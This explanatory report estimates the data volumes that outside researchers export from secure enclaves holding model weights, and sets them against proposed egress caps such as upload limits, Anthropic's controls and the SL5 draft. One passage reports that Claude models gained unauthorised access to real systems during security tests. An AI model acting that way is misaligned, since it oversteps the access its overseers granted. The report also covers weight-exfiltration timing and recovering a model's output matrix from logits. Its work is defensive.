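# How Much Data Outside Researchers Need to Export When Studying Large AI Models in Secure Environments

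## What do researchers take out of an environment that holds model weights?

Large language models are programs whose behaviour depends on a very long list of learned numbers, the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so companies that sell access to their best models usually keep the weights secret. Outside researchers can still study such a model inside an enclave, a secured computing environment that holds the weights and controls what data may leave. The weights stay inside, but the researchers have to take out at least the figures for their paper.

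Suppose a university team wants to build a lie detector for a model that it may not copy. Inside the enclave, the team asks the model several thousand questions, telling it to answer half honestly and half dishonestly, and records the numbers the model computes as it answers. The team then fits a probe, a small classifier that uses those numbers to estimate whether the model is lying. It now has an accuracy figure, the model's answers, the recordings and the probe, and must decide which of these to take out. The accuracy figure is enough for a paper. The answers would let a colleague check that the model lied when told to. The recordings would let the team fit a better probe later without returning to the enclave. The probe would let others monitor the same model for lies, provided they can also read the numbers inside it.

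Teams with only a few days inside the environment have an obvious reason to take more out, so that they can analyse their recordings later. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

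### The quantities behind the sums

A byte is eight binary digits, enough for one ordinary English character. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes, a terabyte (TB) is a thousand gigabytes, and a petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes. The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of weights, also called parameters, times the number of bytes per weight. The calculations below use an example model with 1 trillion weights of one byte each, or 1 TB in total.

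Language models read and write tokens, which are usually pieces of words. A tokenizer replaces each piece of text with a whole number that identifies an entry in a fixed vocabulary. *How LLMs Actually Work* (0xkato, 2026) puts modern vocabularies at tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries, and the example model has 160,000. One token represents about four bytes of English text.

The model turns each token into a row of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers that each change it. The length of the row is the model's width, and the numbers in the row for one token at one layer are called activations. The example model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, so it produces 61 × 7,168 = 437,248 activations for every token, counting one row per layer. This count leaves out the intermediate numbers that each layer computes. Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of tools for studying the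 company's Gemma 3 models, covers three sites in every layer. A team that recorded all three would keep roughly three times as many numbers.

After the last layer the model gives every entry in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software then picks the next token according to those probabilities. The example model produces 160,000 probabilities per token, nearly all of them close to zero.

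The size of the tools that researchers train on activations depends on the model's width. The simplest probe multiplies each of the 7,168 numbers at one layer by its own coefficient, sums the results, adds a constant, and classifies a high total as "lying". It therefore consists of 7,169 numbers. A steering vector consists of 7,168 numbers, which researchers add to the activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour, for instance to make it more candid.

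Dictionaries are a good deal larger. A dictionary is usually a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break activations into many separate features, only a few of them active at once, and to rebuild the original row from those few. Google compares it to a biologist's microscope. For each feature the dictionary needs one row of coefficients to detect it and another to write it back, which makes about 2 × 7,168 = 14,336 numbers per feature. Google publishes dictionaries with roughly 16,000 to 1 million features. (It calls that count the dictionary's width, which has nothing to do with the width of the model.)

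### The kinds of export

The table runs roughly from small exports to large ones. The counts are worked out from the example model's shape.

| Export | Contents | What sets its size |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and scores | Text, charts, accuracy figures | The number of pages and test results |
| Generated text | The model's answers and written reasoning | About four bytes per token |
| Token probabilities | The chances the model gave to possible next tokens | Up to 160,000 numbers per token |
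| Activations | The model's intermediate numbers | 7,168 numbers per token for each layer recorded |
| Trained tools | Probes, steering vectors, dictionaries | From 7,168 numbers for a steering vector to 14,336 per feature for a dictionary |

This order is approximate. A full set of probabilities for one token holds as many numbers as the activations of 22 layers, so a team that records a single layer exports far less than a team that keeps every probability. If a team keeps only the ten most likely tokens at each step, the probabilities take up very little space. Trained tools come last because dictionaries are large, but a single probe is small and belongs near the top, next to the scores.

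How an export grows matters as much as its initial size. Text, probabilities and activations grow with every token the team runs through the model, while a probe has 7,169 numbers whether the team trained it on a thousand answers or ten million.

The data a team can export depends first on its access to the model. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. Black-box access lets evaluators query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as activations or the logarithms of the token probabilities. White-box access covers the whole system, including gradients (measurements of how the output would shift if a given internal number changed) and the ability to train the model further. They report that evaluators are often restricted to black-box access, so many current evaluations have no activations to export.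 The lie-detector team needs at least grey-box access.

White-box work can also produce outputs as large as the model, which the table leaves out. These include a full set of gradients for the weights, which has one number per weight, and a copy of the model after further training. Letting such a copy out would defeat the enclave's main purpose, which is to keep the weights inside.

The size of an export is a poor guide to its sensitivity. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator may be able to work out a model's width from its log-probabilities, and companies regard such design details as trade secrets. Limits on outgoing bytes address the narrower danger of somebody smuggling out the weights themselves, which takes a lot of bytes.

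### Stored data and exported data

Most of the data a study produces never has to leave the enclave. The lie-detector team might fill many disks with activations from all 61 layers, find that one layer in the middle works best, and delete the rest. The enclave's operator has to pay for the disks, but the activations stored on them do not count as exports.

Any data that cross the enclave's boundary are an export, whatever route they take. This includes a results file sent to a laptop and, strictly speaking, a page of transcripts that a researcher reads on a remote screen. If the export limit is measured in bytes, a file that is sent out again to correct a mistake counts twice.

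Researchers already work this way on models that are not secret. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes a programming library and a shared computing service. With the library, NNsight, a researcher writes an experiment as instructions to read some activations, change others, and compute something from the result. NNsight packs the instructions into a graph and sends it to NDIF, a service that keeps large models loaded. NDIF carries out the instructions during the model's computation. Intermediate values stay on the server, which returns only the values that the researcher marked with a save command.

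Their small demonstration gives Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three internal numbers in one layer to 10. This changes the model's next word to "lie".

The code for this demonstration saves the model's complete output, which contains a score for every vocabulary entry at every position in the prompt. It picks out the top-scoring token only afterwards, on the researcher's own machine. The researcher needs only that token. The extra data is negligible for a single four-word prompt, but over millions of prompts in an enclave that limits outgoing data, it would be worth moving that one line of code to select the token before saving. For the example model, this change would replace at least 160,000 exported numbers per prompt with one.

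Unlike an enclave, NDIF serves models whose weights are already public, is designed to reduce traffic and cost, and lets the researcher decide what to save. In an enclave, somebody else has to approve what goes out. But the same technical approach would work there, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that NNsight can express training loops as well as simple readings. The lie-detector team could therefore train its probe next to the model, storing up to 437,248 numbers for every token it ran and exporting 7,169 in total.

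### Checking the example model against a real one

The example model has the shape of Kimi K2.7-Code, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in June 2026. Its published configuration, as collected by the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 1 trillion parameters, 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and a vocabulary of 163,840. NVIDIA (2026) gives the same parameter count, layers and width for the preceding version, Kimi K2.6, and so does *Kimi K2 Base*, Moonshot AI's description of the 2025 original. The example model's vocabulary is about 2% smaller than Kimi K2.7-Code's, which doesn't affect any conclusion.

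A trillion parameters is a normal size for a large open model in late 2026. The French company Mistral lists 1.05 trillion for Mistral Large 4, whose weights it released openly in October. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The Kimi models store each weight at a different precision from the example, which changes the size calculation. A weight can be stored in 16 bits (two bytes), 8 bits (one byte) or 4 bits (half a byte), with some precision lost at each step down. At those sizes, a trillion weights take up 2 TB, 1 TB or 500 GB. In Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), a compressed version of an earlier Kimi model, going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the size on disk by about 75%, as expected.

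Real files are a little larger than these round figures. In *Kimi K2 Thinking*, Willison (2025) recorded 1.03 TB for the original Kimi K2, which Moonshot stores mostly at 8 bits, and 594 GB for its successor, K2 Thinking, which uses 4 bits. K2.7-Code uses the same 4-bit method, and its files in one repository, *Kimi K2.7 Code*, total 595 GB.

Kimi takes up 595 GB rather than 500 because of how Moonshot compresses it. Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 384 sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them plus one that all tokens share. Moonshot compresses only the 384 selectable experts to 4 bits and keeps the rest of the model at higher precision. It also has to store a scaling factor for each group of 32 compressed weights.

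An estimate from the published dimensions accounts for the whole difference. Each expert has three grids of 7,168 × 2,048 weights, so 60 layers of 384 experts hold about 1.015 trillion weights, which take up 507 GB at half a byte each. Scaling factors, at two bytes each, add 63 GB. The other roughly 12 billion weights, also at two bytes each, add 24 GB. The total is about 595 GB, the size of the published files.

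### The export ratio

The export ratio is the size of an export divided by the size of the weights:

$$\text{export ratio} = \frac{\text{bytes exported}}{\text{bytes of weights}}$$

If a team takes 10 GB out of an enclave that holds the example model, the ratio is 10 GB / 1 TB, or 1%. The ratio can exceed 100%, because the weights have a fixed size and a recording grows for as long as the team keeps running the model. The 10 GB might be transcripts that contain no weights, so a ratio of 1% doesn't mean that the team has taken 1% of the model.

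The ratio depends on how the developer stores the weights. The same 10 GB is 0.5% of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, 1% at 8 bits and about 1.7% of the 595 GB in which Moonshot publishes K2.7-Code. The researchers' data need not change between these cases, because activations in the example take two bytes per number whatever the precision of the weights. So if a developer limits exports to a fixed fraction of the model's size, compressing the model from 8 bits to 4 cuts the researchers' allowance nearly in half, perhaps without the developer meaning to.

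The model's design matters even more, because experts add a very large number of weights without making the model wider or deeper, and the number of activations per token depends only on width and depth. A common rule of thumb puts the weights of a conventional model, one without experts, at about 12 × layers × width². With 61 layers and a width of 7,168, that gives roughly 38 billion weights, or 38 GB at one byte each. Such a model would produce as many activations per token as the example model, so a 10 GB recording that is 1% of the example model's size would be more than a quarter of the conventional model's.

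## How large are the proposed caps on outgoing data?

Nobody appears to have published a cap for outside researchers, either in bytes or as a share of the model. The published proposals concern companies that serve customers continuously, or a developer's own network. Most of them don't specify a number, but they explain how to choose one, and most of that reasoning also applies to research.

### Why a limit on bytes protects the weights

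An egress cap limits how many bytes may leave the enclave in a given time. The equipment counts every outgoing byte, whoever sent it and whatever it contains, so an intruder who controls every computer inside the enclave still can't send data out faster than the cap allows. Most other defences against theft, such as passwords, approvals and monitoring software, have to tell a thief from a legitimate user, and a thief who has the right account or knows the right flaw gets past them.

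A cap of this kind would do little for a password, which fits into any message. It helps with weights because the file is so large. The shortest possible time to steal a model over the network is

$$\text{time to leak} = \frac{\text{size of the weights}}{\text{permitted rate}}$$

The table applies the formula to the example model. The top row is a fast connection with no cap at all.

| Permitted rate | As a connection speed | Time to leak 1 TB |
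|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 TB a day | 93 megabits per second | 1 day |
| 100 GB a day | 9.3 megabits per second | 10 days |
| 10 GB a day | 930 kilobits per second | 100 days |
| 1 GB a day | 93 kilobits per second | 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years |

A cap of 1 GB a day for the whole enclave would average out to less than twice the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem.

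These times assume that the thief uses the entire allowance from the start and that nobody else uses any of it. In practice, legitimate traffic uses part of the allowance, which slows the theft, but compressing the weights leaves the thief with less data to send.

A cap should make copying out the whole model take longer than the operator needs to detect and stop an intruder. If a company expects to do that within 30 days, the cap for the 1 TB example model has to stay below about 33 GB a day (1 TB / 30). A model three times the size would get the same protection from a cap of 100 GB a day, so it makes sense to tie the cap to the size of the model.

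The guarantee holds only if the cap covers every way out, including a disk in somebody's pocket, and the intruder can't tamper with the device that enforces it. Ryan Greenblatt worked out the idea for language models in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He imagines a data centre with a single entrance for people, power and cables. Guards search everyone who leaves. Several independent devices, perhaps from different manufacturers, count the data on the outgoing cable, which is too slow to carry the weights out in a short time. He thinks a committed company could build this, because counting bytes is much simpler than judging what they mean.

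Even a perfect cap would not stop an intruder from running the model on the company's own machines. Greenblatt considers this a serious problem, but probably a much smaller one than theft of the weights.

### Upload limits for a company with customers

Greenblatt was considering a data centre that serves a company's best model to paying users. A cap there can't be lower than the traffic those users need. The scheme therefore depends on how much text the model will generate over its lifetime, compared with the model's size.

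Greenblatt's argument that a model's total output might be comparable to its size starts from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb that a developer gets the most capable model for a given amount of computing by training it on about 20 tokens per parameter. He argues that a company's best model probably won't process more than ten to a hundred times as many tokens in use as it was trained on, and perhaps far fewer, because a company that expected heavier use would do better to spend more on training. Much of the text a model processes is also input from users, which doesn't need to be sent back out. He concludes that total output probably won't exceed the size of the model by more than a few factors of ten.

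If the example model generated 20 trillion tokens, as many as the rule suggests for its training, the text would still come to 80 TB, or 80 times the size of the weights. The argument is also weaker for cheap, popular models, which companies keep small and run heavily. Greenblatt acknowledges this, and says he is very unsure of the ratio even for the best models.

His main remedy is to compress the text before it leaves. The company trains a weaker model, whose theft would matter little, to imitate the strong one, and puts a copy on each side of the boundary. The sender then transmits only the information that the weak model needs to reconstruct the strong model's answer. Tokens that the weak model would have predicted require sending almost no data.

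Greenblatt worked through the scheme's numbers for GPT-6, which was then still far off. He assumed that its weights would take up 100 TB and that it would write a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in all. At four bytes per token, the books would take up 3.2 PB, 32 times the size of the weights. He optimistically assumed that compression could reduce each token to a tenth of a bit, which would bring the total down to 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

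There is little evidence for that degree of compression. In an experiment for the same article, Fabien Roger trained a small model to imitate a larger one's answers to simple instructions and measured how well it predicted new answers. The result was below one bit per token and improved as both models grew, but Greenblatt doubted that the method would get below a tenth of a bit without further measures. At one bit per token, the 8 billion books take up 100 TB, as much as the model. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore depends on a tenfold improvement that the experiment did not reach.

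Greenblatt put about 25% on the claim that a company can fairly cheaply make it impossible to extract the weights without getting past the building's physical security. He put about 60% on the weaker claim that compressing outputs and restricting uploads is a useful line of defence and worth some real effort, even without a strong guarantee. He says he is not a security expert, and no expert had reviewed the article, so these are one informed person's guesses. He didn't propose a cap in bytes.

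Daily traffic is a better guide to how large such a cap would have to be. Greenblatt cites a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the company generated around 100 billion words a day. That is roughly 140 billion tokens, or 560 GB of plain text. Use of these systems has grown much since then, so 1 TB a day is a cautious round figure for a large provider. A cap high enough to allow all of this text would also allow someone to export the example model in a day.

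Compression would also help here. The estimates below assume that a provider sends 1 TB of text a day through one boundary and sets the cap at exactly that amount.

| How the provider sends the text | Cap needed | Time to leak 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, four bytes per token | 1 TB a day | 1 day |
| One bit per token | 31 GB a day | 32 days |
| A tenth of a bit per token | 3.1 GB a day | 320 days |

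A real cap would have to be higher than average traffic requires, because it must accommodate the busiest hours. Splitting the traffic across several sites lowers the cap each site needs. With ten equal sites, each needs a tenth of the allowance, so a thief who has broken into one needs ten times as long to steal the same amount of data.

Because a lab's own researchers may run the model far more than any customer, Greenblatt suggests that they work in a second data centre beside the one that holds the weights, with limits on what leaves each. He says the lab could also subsidise other heavy users to work there if their data can stay on the local network. He gives no figure for either group.

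### Anthropic's controls

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included limits of this kind. The company called them preliminary egress bandwidth controls, and they restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments where the model's weights are stored. In its longer report on the protections, which covers more than 100 new security controls, Anthropic singles out this one as unusual and experimental.

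The limits serve partly as an alarm. Moving a very large file uses an unusual amount of bandwidth, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic also had to work out where its data were flowing before it could restrict them, which improved its ability to detect intruders in general. In the longer term, it aims for a rate so low that even an attacker who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being caught. The report adds that it may eventually be necessary to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, and describes the bandwidth controls as a step towards that.

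In 2025, this was a goal the system had not yet met. The company did not disclose the rate it had set or the rate it was aiming for.

Anthropic's later publications don't fill the gap. An appendix to its February 2026 risk report lists egress controls first among ten notable measures for protecting weights. Anthropic claims that these controls make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, not that they prevent it. The appendix also excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from the threats ASL-3 is meant to withstand.

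According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the next risk report still includes bandwidth limits among the ten controls, but the company has blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Readers therefore can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have exceptions.

The most recent change is at Anthropic, which reported on 31 August 2026 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic made the change as part of a security drive that began in April. A connection must now be allowed before it can carry data, which reduces the number of ways out but does not limit how many bytes an approved connection may carry.

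The company may well have a precise number that it keeps private, since it has little reason to reveal the limit to attackers. But a researcher planning a project still has no number to work with.

### The SL5 draft standard

The most demanding proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies and government. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A system at that level should be able to withstand the most capable states, which might put the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion into a single operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what this would require. It concentrates on measures that companies must begin years in advance to have the option of SL5 security by 2028 or 2029.

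In their design, a developer does its most sensitive work on an air-gapped network. That network contains Weight Enclaves, each inside a single building, which hold every system that needs direct access to the weights. The draft places mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, inside these enclaves, along with training and everyday running of the model. Hardware limits how fast data can pass from a Weight Enclave to the surrounding network. This cap is supposed to hold even if every detection system fails during a theft.

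Thiergart and colleagues say the cap works only if the protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Otherwise, the organisation needs other controls. They don't define "substantially", but in terms of the export ratio, all the outputs that have to leave during the period of protection must total well under 100% of the size of the weights.

The draft's one example of work that may fail this condition is training a single model at several sites. The sites have to exchange updates, and a full set of gradients can be as large as the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under the cap or may require very different methods. They raise the possibility that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media. The draft requires any transfer that exceeds a Weight Enclave's limit to travel on encrypted media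 with physical safeguards.

A large research export might still be possible under a strict cap, because the operator could approve a particular disk and send it out under guard. But the draft describes this route for transfers between a developer's own enclaves, and an operator might be much less willing to hand a disk to a university.

The draft also doesn't specify the size of the cap. Organisations are to set it according to the size of their models and the attackers they are concerned about, and an appendix lists the specific thresholds as an open question. The cap applies to data moving from the Weight Enclave to the developer's internal network. That network has no outside connection, so an outside team would need a further procedure to export its results.

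### How a research budget would differ

The closest thing to published rules for outsiders is the set of practices that Anthropic asked its external testers to adopt in August 2026, which puts no limit on the volume of answers or records that testers may keep. Anthropic made the request after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and the practices are meant to keep the model from reaching systems it should not touch. Testers should run the model's actions in a sealed environment with no internet access, where the only permitted connection is to the service through which the model answers. They should also check the seal before each test, state in every prompt what the model may and may not do, and monitor the model as it works.

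A cap designed for customers would be a poor guide to how much data researchers should be allowed to export. Customer traffic never stops, so the cap has to be a rate, and that rate has to be high enough to meet customers' needs. At a large provider, the same cap would let a research team export 1 TB a day, the size of the entire example model. A research project ends and has no customers to serve, so its operator can set an information budget, a fixed total for the whole project, far below a day's worth of commercial traffic.

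### Three illustrative budgets

No published figure exists, so the three budgets below are assumed for comparison with real research. No company or standards body has proposed them. Each budget covers every byte that leaves the enclave over one project. The third column shows how many projects it would take to steal the whole model if each used its entire budget on weights and none exported the same ones. The last column shows how long a provider that sends its customers 1 TB of text a day would take to send the same amount.

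| Share of the weights | Budget for the example model | Full budgets needed to remove the model | Equivalent customer traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 GB | 100 | 14 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1 GB | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 0.01% | 100 MB | 10,000 | 9 seconds |

The same percentages of Kimi K2.7-Code's 595 GB come to about 6 GB, 600 MB and 60 MB.

Exports add up across sessions, so an operator would have to keep a running total for each project and for all projects together. Suppose it hosts 20 projects a year, all secretly working for the same thief. With a budget of 1% per project, exporting the entire example model would take five years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. It would take 50 years with a budget of 0.1% and 500 years with 0.01%.

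On these numbers, an operator with a few dozen projects has little reason to set the budget below 1% just to prevent theft of the weights. An operator with many more projects has a stronger reason. With 200 projects a year, the same conspiracy would need six months to succeed under a 1% budget and five years under a 0.1% budget.

An operator could also combine a budget with a rate cap, and for short visits the rate may matter more. At 100 GB a day, a team could export its full 1% budget of 10 GB in under two and a half hours, but at 1 GB a day it would need ten days. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At 1 GB a day, a team with that little time could not use up its budget, even if it started exporting on the first morning.

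## How much data are papers, scores and model outputs?

For the example model, the three illustrative budgets are 10 GB, 1 GB and 100 MB. Papers and scores use very little of any of them. Text starts to take up a significant share when a team exports millions of answers or the full logs of AI agents, and token probabilities do so at much smaller export volumes.

### Papers and figures

A research paper takes up about 4 MB. Apruzzese and Fass (2026) downloaded 1,101 arXiv papers from May 2025 as PDFs, which totaled 4.41 GB. OpenAlex's *Full-text PDFs* describes an archive of about 60 million research papers that takes up roughly 250 TB, or 4.2 MB per paper. The example model is about 250,000 times as large as a typical paper.

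Figures probably take up most of a paper's file size. OpenAlex keeps the text of 43 million works in a machine-readable format, and these files average only about 470 kB, including the markup for headings and references. A team that needs to save space could export the numbers behind its charts and draw the charts outside the secure environment.

Source files are slightly larger than the PDFs built from them. For 1,013 of the May 2025 submissions, they came to 5.53 GB raw and 4.59 GB compressed, or roughly 5.5 MB and 4.5 MB per paper. They are also riskier to export. Apruzzese and Fass found that 27% of the source data in about 600,000 submissions from 2015 to 2025 was not used to make the PDF. The unused data included images, private documents and comments that revealed unpublished work. An enclave operator would do better to approve the finished PDF than its source files.

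Interactive figures can be far larger than papers. One kind that matters for this field is the attribution graph, which partly reveals the steps a model took internally to decide on an output (Anthropic, 2025). Each point in the graph is typically a feature from a dictionary, and each link records how strongly one feature influenced another. Readers explore the graph in a web browser, so the file has to contain every point and link they might click on.

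Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, warns users of its graph software that the files can be large. A graph for the prompt "1 2" on a small Google model takes 2 MB, and some graphs exceed 100 MB. One graph of that size would use up the 0.01% budget, and a hundred would use up the 1% budget. The files grow quickly because the number of possible links rises with the square of the number of features. 1,000 features form about 500,000 pairs, and 5,000 features form about 12.5 million. Printing a few graphs as static pictures avoids the problem, but readers can't explore them.

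### Scores and per-question results

A table of accuracy figures for nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) holds 81 numbers and takes up less than 1 kB.

Per-question results are larger because they have one row for every attempt at every question, but they are usually still smaller than the paper that discusses them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 attempts by AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps. The attempts cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds (the prompts, tools and control code that turn a model into an agent). If each row takes 100 bytes to record the model, scaffold, task and outcome, the whole dataset is about 3 MB.

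A team that needs only the outcomes can use much less space. If the questions are in a fixed order, each right-or-wrong result takes one bit, so a million results fit in 125 kB.

### Answers and written reasoning

If a team asks the example model a million questions and the average answer is 500 tokens long, at four bytes per token the answers come to

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 500 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 2 \text{ GB},$$

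or 0.2% of the weights. That is a fifth of the 1% budget and twice the 0.1% budget. Few studies need so many answers. The lie-detector team, with 5,000 questions, would export about 10 MB of text.

Ordinary compression programs shrink English text to roughly a third of its size, which would bring the million answers down to about 700 MB, under the 0.1% budget. Greenblatt's compression scheme would bring them down to about 63 MB, at one bit per token. But a reviewer can't read a compressed file, so the operator would have to check the text before compressing it.

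Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, which increases the total again. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning for each 500-token answer, the same million questions would produce 22 GB, or 2.2% of the size of the weights. Compressed to a third, this would be about 7 GB, which fits the 1% budget. The reasoning is often what safety researchers most want to read, since it may contain a plan that the answer leaves out. A team short of space could export every answer but include the reasoning for only a tenth of them, which would take 4 GB uncompressed.

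### Agent logs

The log of an agent's work is much longer than a single answer because it contains everything the model wrote and everything its tools returned, including web pages, program output and error messages. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks of programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and they released all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens.

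That is an average of about 115,000 tokens per run, or 460 kB of text at four bytes per token. The full set comes to 10 GB, which is 1% of the example model's size. So the raw text from a large public test of agents, done inside an enclave on a model of that size, would use up the largest of the three budgets. The dataset has since grown to the 29,923 runs analysed in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. If the newer runs are as long as the older ones, the text of all 29,923 comes to nearly 14 GB.

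Much of this text is probably repetition. Kapoor and colleagues count the tokens in calls to the models, and an agent usually sends the whole conversation so far with each new call. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each. The finished conversation has 20,000 tokens, but the ten calls contain

$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 110{,}000$$

tokens between them, close to the measured average. Storing each piece of text once would cut this log by more than four-fifths and lose nothing, provided the agent never edited its earlier messages. If the typical run looked like this, the text of the full set would shrink from 10 GB to about 2 GB, before any ordinary compression.

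The file format also adds to the size. *IdeaTrail* (2026) describes a collection of 1,170 logs of agents developing ideas for scientific research. The messages contain 92.19 million tokens, or about 370 MB at four bytes per token. The full records, which also include labels, tool definitions and other structure, contain 135.98 million tokens, or about 540 MB. Every record repeats the same seven tool definitions, which a team could export once. The actual sizes may differ because punctuation and code split into tokens differently from English.

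| Collection | Runs | Tokens | Estimated size | Share of the example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IdeaTrail*, messages only | 1,170 | 92 million | 370 MB | 0.04% |
| *IdeaTrail*, full records | 1,170 | 136 million | 540 MB | 0.05% |
| Kapoor and colleagues, all calls | 21,730 | 2.5 billion | 10 GB | 1% |

These estimates leave out images, which can take up more space than the text. Some web agents work from screenshots. If a run includes 20 screenshots of 500 kB each, the images add 10 MB, more than twenty times the size of the text in an average run. At that size, 1,000 runs would fill the 1% budget. A team could shrink the screenshots or export them only for the runs it wants to discuss.

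Cost also limits how much text a team will produce. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $4 per megabyte of log. At that price, a team would have to spend more than $40,000 running the model to exceed the 1% budget with text alone. The price depends heavily on the model. In September 2025, a million tokens of output cost $75 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Token probabilities

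Token probabilities show how likely each token in an answer was and what the model might have written instead. A team can use them to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, or to see when a model that refused a request was close to complying.

Each entry in a list of likely tokens takes about six bytes, four for the token's number in the vocabulary and two for its probability, usually stored as a logarithm. Listing the 20 most likely tokens at each step therefore takes 120 bytes per token of text. The million answers contain 500 million tokens, so their lists total 60 GB, or 6% of the size of the weights. That is six times the 1% budget, while the plain text alone took up a fifth of it.

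Keeping every logit is out of the question at this scale. At two bytes each, the example model's 160,000 logits take up 320 kB for every token it writes, or 80,000 times the size of the token's text. The 1% budget holds

$$\frac{10 \text{ GB}}{320 \text{ kB}} \approx 31{,}000 \text{ tokens},$$

about 62 answers of 500 tokens. Some 6,250 answers would take up as much space as the model itself.

| What the team keeps for a million answers | Size | Share of the weights |
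|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, one bit each | 125 kB | 0.00001% |
| Text | 2 GB | 0.2% |
| Text and the probability of each token in it | 3 GB | 0.3% |
| Text and the 20 likeliest tokens at each step | 62 GB | 6.2% |
| All logits | 160 TB | 16,000% |

In many studies, a small part of the probabilities is enough. For multiple-choice questions, the team may need only the probabilities of the letters A to D at the position where the model answers. Those take eight bytes per question, or 8 MB for a million questions.

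Full logits also pose a danger that a limit on bytes does not address. In most language models, the final step multiplies the last row of activations, $h$, by a fixed grid of weights, $W$:

$$z = W h$$

In the example model, $h$ has 7,168 numbers and $W$ has 160,000 rows and 7,168 columns, so every set of logits is a mixture of the same 7,168 columns. Someone who collects the logits for somewhat more than 7,168 varied tokens can count the independent columns to find the model's width. They can also reconstruct $W$, apart from rounding and an unknown change of coordinates. This requires only about 2.3 GB of logits, well within the 1% budget. $W$ contains about 1.1 billion weights, which is only 0.1% of the model's total and far from a working copy, but an operator who wants to keep every weight inside would have to restrict the export of full logits specifically, as well as limit export size.

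### What left the enclave in two pilots

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, took part in two published pilots in which an outside party tested a model inside an enclave. The enclaves were cloud machines whose processors encrypt their memory, so that even the cloud company can't read the data.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small 2024 test with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, stood in for the institute's secret questions. A researcher wrote the test using fake versions of both. The two organisations then reviewed and approved the code, the enclave ran it, and only the researcher who had started the test received the results. Afterwards the enclave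 shut down and erased whatever remained.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data in, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Trask and colleagues do not report the size of the results, but they must have been very small. If GPT-2 wrote 500 tokens for each row, its five answers came to about 10 kB. Even the smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, or about 250 MB at two bytes each, so the export ratio would have been about 0.004%.

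The 2026 pilots used real secrets. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's smaller models without seeing its weights, and without Google seeing their prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) names the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One evaluator, the AI-auditing non-profit AVERI, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give harmful answers on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts.

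The paper is unclear about what AVERI took out. Trask and colleagues' diagram of the method shows the enclave sending "aggregate metrics" to the evaluator, which would mean summary figures such as the percentage of harmful answers. But they write that in the experiment, AVERI encrypted and decrypted the prompts and outputs, and its staff evaluated the outputs.

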